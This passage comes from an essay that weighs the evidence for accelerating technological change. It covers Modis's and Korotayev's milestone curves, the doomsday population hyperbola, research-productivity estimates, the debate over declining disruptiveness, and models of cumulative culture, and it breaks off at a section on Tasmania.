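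In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to 27 of these values, numbering the milestones in order instead of using their dates. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before. On the S-curve, the gaps shrink until total complexity is halfway to its ceiling, which he placed around 1990, and then lengthen. He reported a confidence level of 70 percent for the S-curve and 30 percent for the exponential. These figures are the chances of seeing a fit at least as poor if the curve is correct, so the data were compatible with both. The same method applied to another author's 13 events gave a midpoint around 1860. He called this agreement exceptionally good, though he thought it must be partly luck. In 2006 he wrote that there were too many uncertainties "to take these fits seriously".

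Modis's exponential curve differs from the one Kurzweil uses for computing. It is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time. After the internet in 1995, it gives gaps between milestones of 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. These add up to about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2020. Its failure is therefore not evidence against steady exponential growth in computing.

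In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) reported that the milestones the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033. (The 2002 article gives 2038 because it counted the 38-year gap from 2000 instead of 1995.) In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2022) raised the number of missing milestones to five, repeated the 2033 forecast, and suggested that the milestone might be a group of advances in AI, robotics and other fields.

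Modis then decided that AI had already become a milestone in 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast. For the 2025 paper he limited the analysis to human history and rebuilt the data from 128 entries, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited. He now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) keeps a date of around 2050. The table gives the gaps between the latest milestones on his list. The last column starts from the 103-year gap and shortens each later gap by a factor of 2.1.

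| Milestone | Year | Years until the next | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 48 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 23 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 11 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 27–29 (forecast) | 5 |

Neither curve has passed the test. The exponential predicted the second 46-year gap and the latest gap, of 28 years, badly. The S-curve came closer on the latest gap, predicting 38 years where the exponential predicted 13, but the slowdown that distinguishes the S-curve has not happened. The latest gap is the shortest in the table, and to fit it, Modis had to move the peak of his curve from about 1990 to about 2015. If he can move the peak after every new milestone, he can always claim that the slowdown is about to begin.

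Modis's new forecast can at least be tested. It predicts no comparable milestone until about 2050, followed by gaps of 35 to 40 years and then 57 to 71 years. An equally important event in the 2030s would count strongly against it, though Modis would probably decide whether the event was important enough. His current table includes social media in the milestone for 2023, although he had once rejected Facebook as a milestone.

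Modis has also changed his estimates of AI's importance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), he expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, and two years later he expected it to add slightly more. By his formula, the ranking depends only on whether the gap after AI will be longer or shorter than 28 years, so changing the forecast date by a year or two is enough to reverse it.

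### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to Modis's original milestones by calendar date. Following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, he divided one by each gap to get a rate of milestones per year. The best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

The formula gives a rate of about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. The rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, since an exponential curve fits the same points badly.

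Panov had drawn up his own list of 20 turning points without knowing of Modis's work, and the two shared no sources. His list gives almost the same formula, in which the pace of change becomes infinite in 2027. In both cases, the curve accounts for more than 99.8 percent of the variation. Korotayev takes this as evidence of a simple law governing billions of years of evolution. But he thinks the late 2020s will probably mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow, and he does not expect an explosion of technology then.

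The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the rates differ by a factor of about 130 million on Modis's list and about 60 million on Panov's, so any curve with roughly the right slope will account for nearly all the variation. The date of infinity also depends almost entirely on the last few gaps, because moving it by 30 years does not visibly change the fit to events thousands or millions of years ago. If the 2029 formula had continued to hold after 1995, milestones would have followed in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts only one in that period.

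The differences between the lists are also a problem for Korotayev's law. Only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date on both. For the period since 1400, Modis's original list has the Renaissance, the industrial revolution, modern physics, the transistor and DNA, and the internet. Panov's has early manufacturing and printing, the steam and electricity of the 1830s, the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of communism in 1991. When different events produce the same curve, the regularity may come from how people space events on a long timeline. The formula makes each gap between milestones about half the time that remains until 2029. An author who chose one event each time the distance to the present halved would get almost the same spacing.

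### The population curve that ended in November 2026

Population is a better measure than milestones, because historians can estimate it without deciding which events were important. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They found that world population since the time of Christ had closely followed the equation

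N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The fraction 0.87 of a year is what gives 13 November. Their own margin of error was about five and a half years either way. The date passed with about 8.3 billion people alive.

The next table compares Korotayev's simpler version, 215 billion divided by (2027 − t), with standard historical estimates and, from 1950 on, United Nations figures.

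| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 170 |
| 1000 | 209 | 265 |
| 1500 | 408 | 425 |
| 1800 | 947 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,690 | 1,630 |
| 1950 | 2,790 | 2,500 |
| 1970 | 3,770 | 3,700 |
| 2000 | 7,960 | 6,200 |
| 2020 | 30,700 | 7,900 |

On this curve, the percentage growth rate has to keep rising, from 1.6 percent a year in 1965 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3.7 percent in 2000. The actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. Population stayed near the curve for another decade only because it had been growing faster than the curve required.

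The growth rate fell because women began having fewer children, about five each in the early 1960s and fewer than two and a half today. More children survived, contraception spread, and more women went to school and took paid work. For most of history, better farming and medicine had allowed more people to live. As incomes rose in the twentieth century, parents increasingly chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

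### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that every person has the same chance of inventing something useful, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population quickly grows to whatever size the available technology can feed. If p is the population and k a constant, the two assumptions give

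dp/dt = kp².

This is hyperbolic growth, in which a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. It is also a human version of the law of accelerating returns, because better technology supports more inventors, who improve technology further. Kremer found that growth rates had been roughly proportional to population for most of the time since one million BC. To explain why the pattern ended, he assumed that above a certain income, people have fewer children as they become richer.

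A second test compares isolated regions instead of relying on the shape of a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them, and they had. By Kremer's figures, Eurasia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometer around 1500, the Americas about a third of a person, and Australia one person for every 40 square kilometers. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The test covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and domesticable animals, but it supports the idea that larger populations innovate faster.

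The same idea could explain part of the milestone pattern. An earlier post on the blog that published *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* proposed a constant rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. Multiplying that rate by the population formula gives 4.3/(2027 − t) breakthroughs per year. This curve has the same form as Korotayev's and is only about twice as high. Human history could therefore have accelerated without individuals becoming more inventive. This explanation can't account for milestones from before humans existed, and it predicts that acceleration should have weakened when population growth did.

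### Growth modes and a stochastic economy

Economic output could in principle keep accelerating after population stopped doing so, because richer societies can invest in machines and research instead of having more children. Economists have described long-run output in two main ways.

The economist Robin Hanson divides human history into separate periods of exponential growth, or modes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three modes to an estimate of world output covering two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, so each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the last. Hanson cautiously suggested that another such jump could come within a century and bring a doubling time measured in days. This prediction extrapolates from only two earlier jumps.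 The 6.3-year figure is also doubtful, because the world economy has never doubled that quickly and now takes about 20 years to double.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead treated history as one accelerating process with random shocks. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted this model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of output, so an economy four times as large grows about twice as fast. The shocks allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so the model produces a range of dates when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not believe that output could become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its steady recent growth suggests, and could collapse as well as explode.

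Recent growth has been slower than Roodman's model predicts. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, world output grew by almost 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by only about 3 percent a year over the next three decades. Half a century without acceleration is short compared with 12,000 years, but hyperbolic growth should accelerate fastest near its end. Von Foerster's curve also fitted past population very well just before population diverged from it.

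### How good are the ancient figures?

All these models depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Most use population estimates from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2023) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* that many such estimates are little more than guesses. Few states counted their people before the eighteenth century, and researchers often filled the gaps by assuming plausible growth rates. A smooth curve in these figures may therefore reflect those assumptions.

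The estimates for output are less reliable than those for population. In a 2009 review, the economic historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 fictions. Hanson's series came from the economist Brad DeLong, who estimated ancient incomes partly from population growth, using a relationship between the two that he had to assume. The output series therefore does not independently confirm the pattern in population.

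Even if the population estimates are correct, growth did not accelerate steadily. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world had about 50 million people in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000. Growth averaged 0.12 percent a year in the first millennium and 0.04 percent in the second. Kremer's model predicts faster growth in the second, when the population was much larger, but the rate fell by nearly two thirds. Plagues and the collapse of empires can explain the fall, and Roodman's model allows for it by including random shocks. But if a shock can last a thousand years, a twelve-thousand-year record contains too few shocks to establish the underlying trend.

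In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found little reliable evidence that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy before the industrial revolution. A long period of slow, uneven growth followed by one great change in the last few centuries could explain the record about as well as a hyperbola. This uncertainty, which the long computing series also left, matters for forecasting because a hyperbola gives a date for the next great acceleration, whereas a sequence of separate revolutions does not.

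## Do new ideas get harder to find?

In most fields that economists have measured, each further percent of improvement takes more research than the last. Exponential growth has continued in some of them because companies and governments kept paying for more research. The law of accelerating returns can therefore hold as ideas get harder to find, but only if better technology raises research effort fast enough to compensate.

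### Counting innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons center, argued that innovation per person had peaked in the nineteenth century. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's number by the world population. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, innovations per person would rise exponentially, because people would have more and more inventions to build on. If it had a limit, he expected them to rise and then fall, roughly along a bell curve. The bell curve he fitted peaks in 1873, at about 16 innovations a year per billion people, and falls to about six by 2000.

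World population more than quadrupled over the same period. On Huebner's curve, the total number of innovations per year rises from about 23 in 1873 to about 41 around 1980, then falls to about 36 in 2000. The total matters more for how fast technology changes, but the number per person is relevant to one part of Kurzweil's theory, that better tools make inventors more productive.

But world population is a poor measure of the number of inventors, because much of its growth was in poor countries that did little research. Huebner acknowledged this problem, so he also counted the patents that US residents received per head of the US population. His count peaked in 1916. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, the rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. It fell for most of the next decade and began to rise again around 2010. In 2019 the US Patent Office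 granted residents about 167,000 patents, or roughly 510 per million people, whereas the ten-year averages on Huebner's chart never reach 400. Patents per head have therefore not followed his bell curve, although changes in patent law and company strategy also affect these numbers.

Huebner defended his population measure as conservative because world income per head grew 2.55 times as much as population during the twentieth century, so dividing by income would have produced a steeper decline. He also pointed out that the list inflates the recent total by counting 37 space shuttle missions as separate events. But the list could also understate recent innovation. If a history gives each period a similar amount of space, innovations per person will fall whenever population grows, however much people invent.

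His most dramatic conclusion was that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038. This implies that only about 1,300 important innovations remain. Fitting a bell curve guarantees a limit, because the area under the curve is finite, so the data can't support such a claim. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) describes Modis as taking a middle position, with a long, slow decline instead of a plunge. A review quoted on MetaFilter under the title *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggests another explanation, that people become less interested in new technology as rising incomes satisfy their needs. In that case, innovation could slow even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

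### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Huebner gave every event on the list the same weight. Other researchers have used citations to distinguish work that replaces earlier ideas from work that extends them. Their usual measure is the CD index. Suppose that in the five years after a paper appears, 20 new papers cite it without citing any of its references, 10 cite both it and its references, and 70 cite only its references. The index is the first number minus the second, divided by the total:

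(20 − 10) / (20 + 10 + 70) = 0.1.

A paper scores 1 if none of the later papers that cite it also cite the work it built on, and −1 if all of them do.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become less disruptive. According to *In search of innovative potential*, they analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that disruptiveness had declined continuously in every discipline since the Second World War.

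Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to database entries with no recorded references. Because such a paper has no references on record for later papers to cite, it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from a histogram, but the averages still included them. They were only 4.3 percent of the papers, but they were enough on their own to account for roughly the entire average score of about 0.04. Without them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller. Holst and colleagues also looked up 100 papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references in another database, and found that 93 did list references in the original document. They concluded that the falling average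 mostly reflected better record-keeping.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' database was much worse than their own. About 20 percent of the entries they could check were not research. These included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 were also in the 2023 study's database, which properly recorded the references of 45 of them. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' own statistical adjustment to their original data, papers' disruptiveness scores still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is almost the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

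The reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) makes a good case that some decline remains, but a much smaller one than the original graph showed. In the 2023 article, the average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to zero, more than four times the adjusted decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, reports that *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critique was titled *Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption*, so the critics had also weakened their claim.

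Huang and Xie raise a separate problem, according to *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026). They argue that longer reference lists lower the index mechanically. If the paper in the example had cited more work, and another 100 new papers cited only those extra references, its score would halve to 0.05 without any change in how scientists used the paper. Larregue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to all such indices because researchers have no accepted theory of why scientists cite the papers they do.

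Park, Leahey, Funk and two other researchers listed 105 studies of the question. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most report a decline in disruptiveness, including some that use patent text or competing firms' sales instead of citations. The exceptions include AI research after 2014 and highly disruptive patents after 2008. The declines found in some other subjects, such as mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, are weaker evidence, because the first products in any dataset have no recorded predecessors and may look disruptive for that reason alone.

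One study on the list, covering 41 million papers, found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year. If this is right, breakthroughs are about as frequent as before, but far more research is now published for each one.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" that might make research harder, in which each discovery about a natural system reveals more for scientists to explain. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is the brain. The more closely scientists look at it, the more variation between neurons they find.

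The brain mattered to their argument because they thought faster hardware alone would not produce human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they saw to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain in enough detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

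*Kurzweil responds* (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since his article cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's main reply to Allen's complexity brake was that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes. This limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but it doesn't make the result easy to understand, since even a program of a few lines can behave in ways that nobody can predict without running it.

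Kurzweil expected AI software to come mainly from studying the brain, so Allen and Greaves's argument that neuroscience gets harder as it advances was a serious objection to his account. They may well have been right about neuroscience, but this held AI back less than they expected. Developers have since built powerful AI systems by training neural networks on large amounts of data, with little detailed knowledge of how brains work.

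### Research effort and Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly research becomes harder, which neither side in that exchange did. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* covers products, firms and the whole US economy. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which is estimated by dividing research spending by the average income of male college graduates. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as additional researchers, and a less talented researcher with a lower salary counts for less.

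Research on computer chips has clearly become less productive, although many economists had assumed that research productivity is constant. If it were, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever. In a working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the relevant research effort at 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

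The 18-fold figure depends on which research is included. Other ways of adding it up give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives 352-fold, but that figure is misleading because Intel accounted for just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. Discoveries from other fields, such as materials science, would make chip researchers look more productive, so without them the decline in their productivity would have been even larger.

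Research productivity also fell in most of the other cases. For corn, soybean and wheat yields, it fell by 3 to 10 percent a year, depending on the crop and on which research Bloom and colleagues included. For publicly traded firms, it fell by about 9 percent a year on average. But measured by sales, research productivity rose at about a fifth of the 1,712 firms that the researchers could compare across two decades. It also rose on one of the two measures for cotton, and for some cancers it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

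Falling productivity within each field would matter less if inventors kept opening new ones, as they did when electricity followed steam. Bloom and colleagues tested this across the whole economy using total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold, while total factor productivity growth had fallen by almost half. Research productivity had therefore fallen 41-fold, which means that new fields had not made up for the decline in old ones.

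In the first of Kurzweil's feedback loops, better tools help researchers make further progress. Measured research productivity already includes that help, and it fell anyway, so the problems became harder faster than the tools improved. Chip density kept doubling because the second loop, in which more useful technology attracts more money, brought in enough to offset the decline.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why research should have to deliver constant percentage gains to count as equally productive. Chips had about 3 million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so 18 times the research effort was adding about 3 million times as many transistors each year. Measured by transistors added, research productivity rose about 165,000-fold. The objection makes much less difference for the whole economy, where productivity roughly tripled and the absolute gain per unit of research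 still fell more than tenfold.

### When more effort overcomes rising difficulty

A single equation can describe both the falling productivity of research and the growth that continued in spite of it:

dA/dt = S × A^(1−b).

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of S/A^b. If b is zero, constant effort produces exponential growth. If b is positive, the growth rate falls as technology improves unless effort rises. To keep growth steady, effort has to grow b times as fast as technology.

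Bloom and colleagues estimated b by dividing the yearly decline in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. The last column of the table shows the effort their estimates imply is needed to maintain the same percentage growth after the technology doubles.

| Field | Estimate of b | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Firms, judged by sales | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
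| US economy | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy because chip density doubled so many times, even though each doubling made the next only slightly harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept raising their spending because so many industries wanted better chips.

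With b at 0.2, the equation also implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold, and a doubling would by then have taken about eight years. Research effort can't keep growing at the old rate indefinitely, because that rate was faster than the growth of the world economy. If chip research grew by only 3 percent a year, density would eventually grow by 15 percent a year and double about every four and a half years.

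In this calculation, somebody decides how much to spend on research. To represent Kurzweil's feedback, effort has to depend on technology itself. Let S be proportional to A^g, where g measures how strongly better technology increases research effort. Then

dA/dt = c × A^(1+g−b),

where c is the growth rate at the start, when A is 1. This is the kind of equation that Moravec studied, and it reaches infinity at a finite date only if the exponent is above one. Growth therefore explodes if g is greater than b. It is exponential if they are equal and slower than exponential if g is smaller.

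For example, suppose that technology starts out growing at 10 percent a year and that effort rises in proportion to it, so that g = 1. With the estimate of b for chips, the exponent is 1.8 and the solution is A = (1 − 0.08t)^(−1.25), which becomes infinite after 12.5 years. With the estimate of b for the US economy, the exponent is −1.4 and the solution is A = (1 + 0.24t)^(1/2.4). The table compares these two cases with exponential growth.

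| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 12.5 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, b = 0.2 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 56 | infinite | – |
| g = 1, b = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 148 |
| g = 1, b = 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

In the last case, effort keeps rising for the whole 50 years, but growth slows from 10 percent a year to less than 1 percent.

In the historical data, g was at most equal to b. For chips the two were equal, since an 18-fold rise in effort offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. That equality is partly the result of an assumption, because Bloom and colleagues treated the growth rate of chip density as constant. For the US economy, effort grew by 4.3 percent a year and total factor productivity by about 1.5 percent, so g was about 2.9, below the 3.4 estimated for b. Both values of g describe how research spending happened to rise alongside technology. Population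 growth, education and government policy contributed to that rise, so the relationship may not continue.

Doubling the number of researchers may also produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers will duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues considered a version in which ideas rise with effort to the power of 0.75. This lowers the estimate of b for chips from 0.2 to 0.15, since part of the apparent rise in difficulty was due to duplication. It also weakens the effect of future effort by the same proportion, so growth still explodes only if g is greater than 0.2 (because 0.75 × g must be greater than 0.15).

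Machines that do research could change g considerably. If AI systems did all the work of improving AI software, and the supply of chips stayed fixed, doubling the software's efficiency would let twice as many AI systems run at once. Effort would rise in proportion to technology, as in the example, and growth would explode if b for that software was below one. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses an exponent of 1.39, which means that g exceeds b by 0.39. If g were one, b would be 0.61, well above the estimate for chips but far below that for the economy. If people still had to do some essential part of the research, g would be lower.

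In a passage quoted by Gwern, the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam gives an example in which self-improvement fails. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and concludes that a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. But this understates what the machine could do, since the less intelligent team had already built the machine. If the team's ability is 1 and it built a machine of intelligence 2, the same rule gives successors with intelligence 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching a limit of 4.

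Naam's conclusion that improvement fizzles out still follows, but only after intelligence has doubled again. That conclusion depends on each machine having to design its successor from scratch with a fixed amount of work. In the growth equation, researchers add to what already exists, so even when b is greater than g, technology keeps improving without limit, but more and more slowly.

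## How do technology and culture change each other's pace?

Technology changes how fast people learn, copy and combine ideas. Culture, including education, institutions and values, changes how fast people invent and adopt technology. This two-way influence can speed up, slow or reverse progress. Researchers have built mathematical models of cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that build up over generations because people learn from others and add to what they learned. The models produce steady growth, leveling off, sudden bursts or losses, depending on their assumptions about learning and invention.

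### Presses, schools and families

Writing let people keep more knowledge than anyone could memorize and learn from people they had never met. Printing then made copies cheap. In 2011, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities with a printing press by 1500 grew about 60 percent faster over the next century than similar cities, though they had not grown unusually fast before they got it. Printers might have picked places that were already about to prosper, so Dittmar checked for this using each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had worked and from which presses spread. Computer networks later cut the cost of copying almost to zero and made it much easier to find ideas to combine.

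Culture affects how soon a society uses a new technology. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslims did not open a press for books in Turkish until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg's. Historians disagree about how much of the delay came from official restrictions and how much from weak demand for printed books.

Education and family size also affect the pace of technological change. The 23-fold rise in American research effort since the 1930s required many more people to go to college. But parents chose to have fewer children, which slowed the growth in the number of potential inventors.

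### When existing culture breeds new culture

Many measures of culture, such as counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries, have grown exponentially. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, concluded that passing knowledge on cannot produce this pattern by itself, and that existing culture must also make people more creative.

A simple equation shows why. Let C be the amount of culture, and suppose that

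dC/dt = a + bC − fC,

where a is the rate at which people invent things from scratch, b is the rate at which each existing idea inspires new ones, and f is the rate at which people forget. If people never forget but existing ideas inspire nothing, C grows in a straight line. If they forget a fixed share of what they know each year, it levels off at a/f. Growth is exponential only if b is greater than f, so that ideas inspire successors faster than people lose them.

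This is close to Kurzweil's basic argument, with culture in place of computers. It supports exponential growth but not his stronger claim that the growth rate rises, because b stays constant. For the rate to rise, each idea would have to inspire more successors as culture grew.

### The cost of catching up

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, added a constraint missing from the earlier model, that people have to learn what is already known before they can improve on it. In his main model, everyone has a fixed amount of effort to use over a lifetime. Skills form a sequence, so nobody can learn the tenth without the ninth. Copying a skill takes some effort, and each attempt to invent the next one takes more.

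In one of his simulations, each person has a budget of 1,000 units. Copying a skill takes 5 units and attempting a new one takes 10, and about half of the attempts fail. The first generation has nothing to copy, so each person makes 100 attempts and finds about 50 skills. Each person in the second generation uses 250 units to copy these and has 750 left, enough to find about 37 more. The third generation adds about 28. The total approaches 200, the point at which copying the existing skills uses up the whole budget.

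Halving the effort needed to copy a skill doubles the ceiling to about 400 skills. Halving the effort needed to invent one barely changes the ceiling, but people reach it sooner. By this logic, better textbooks could matter more in the long run than better laboratories.

Mesoudi then let both costs fall as knowledge accumulated, and the number of skills followed an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, and levelling off at about 1,000. With costs fixed at 100 units for copying and 200 for invention, nobody gets beyond nine skills. The ceiling of about 1,000 comes from his assumption that neither cost can fall below one unit. He let the cost of copying fall because people had invented things like the printing press and the internet. He admitted that there was less evidence for this part of the feedback, since fifteenth-century mathematics, for example, did not produce the printing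 press.

There is better evidence that catching up takes longer than it used to. Mesoudi cites the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance at about age 32 in 1900 and about 38 in 2000. Nobel laureates also came to receive their doctorates about four years later. The extra years came at the start of careers, which suggests longer training and not just longer lives.

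However, a longer education does not imply that a ceiling is near. The people in Mesoudi's model all learn a single sequence of skills, whereas real scientists specialize, and teachers drop methods that nobody needs anymore. Children no longer learn the Babylonians' base-60 number system, for example. Mesoudi calls the single sequence a limitation, because combining ideas from different fields is probably a major source of innovation.

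The ceiling also depends on an assumption about how fast people learn. According to *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* (2020), many other models assume that people learn at a rate proportional to the amount they do not yet know. A beginner with twice as much to learn then learns twice as fast, and can always master the same fraction of it in the same time. Mesoudi's ceiling appears when this assumption is dropped. His version is more realistic for human students, who do not learn faster just because there is more to learn, but it may be much less realistic for software, because a new copy of a program starts with everything the original had learned.

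### Lucky leaps and lost toolkits

Archaeologists often find long periods in which tools change little, interrupted by bursts of new ones and occasionally by the loss of many at once. Researchers have attributed this pattern to changes in climate, brains or hands. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, showed that invention can produce the same pattern without an outside cause.

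In a model by Kolodny and colleagues, an occasional lucky leap produces a fundamentally new tool, such as a fishing net. In a simulated population of 100 people, this happens about once every five time steps. The new tool then makes others useful, such as weights to sink the net, or suggests similar ones, such as a net for land animals. Kolodny and colleagues call these additions a toolkit. People can also combine the new tool with older ones and keep the combinations that work.

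The table shows how many tools a population would have after a given number of leaps, if it lost none and found every useful addition before the next leap. The average toolkit has 10.5 tools, and one combination in five is useful, as in some of the simulations.

| Sources of new tools | 5 leaps | 10 leaps | 20 leaps | 40 leaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaps only | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Leaps and toolkits | 58 | 115 | 230 | 460 |
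| Leaps and pairs of leaps | 7 | 19 | 58 | 196 |
| Leaps and combinations of any size | 7 | 26 | 187 | 7,300 |

In the last row, each leap increases the number of tools by about 20 percent, so growth is exponential even though leaps are no more frequent than before. Most tools come from toolkits early on and from combinations later. In another version, a combination can itself be a breakthrough with its own toolkit, and growth is sometimes faster than exponential. As the number of tools rises, the bursts can merge into a smooth curve.

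This is probably the best case that research on culture offers for the law of accelerating returns, but the result depends on the assumptions. When people are slow to find toolkits and combinations, growth can be nearly linear. When people sometimes forget tools, the total usually stops rising at a level that depends on population size. Most losses are small, and people soon reinvent what they lost. But if they lose a tool that came from a lucky leap, they also lose its toolkit and combinations, and can't recover them until another leap occurs.

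A change of environment can cause larger losses, especially after a long period of growth. In the simulations, populations that experience frequent changes mostly accumulate tools that work everywhere. Those that stay in one environment for a long time build up far more specialized tools, and lose most of them when the environment changes.

Specialization carries a similar risk. Kolodny and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which ten people knew everything and the other 90 knew only half of it. This population kept about as many tools as one of fewer than 75 people who all shared their knowledge. Experts are the obvious way around Mesoudi's ceiling, but knowledge is easier to lose when fewer people have it. Writing reduces this danger for anything that people can learn from a book.

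Some inventions may change the process of cultural evolution itself. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a follow-up by the same researchers, attributes the largest and rarest upheavals to such inventions. Plausible examples are farming, which supported larger populations, and writing, which made knowledge harder to lose. After such a change, the old growth rate is a poor guide to the new one. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the 2015 model to several populations and finds that contact between them can also set off a burst, as each gains tools to combine with its own.

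### Did isolation cost Tasmania its tools?

The economist Michael Kremer used isolated regions such as Tasmania as evidence that more people produce more ideas. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that a population can be too small to keep the skills it already has.

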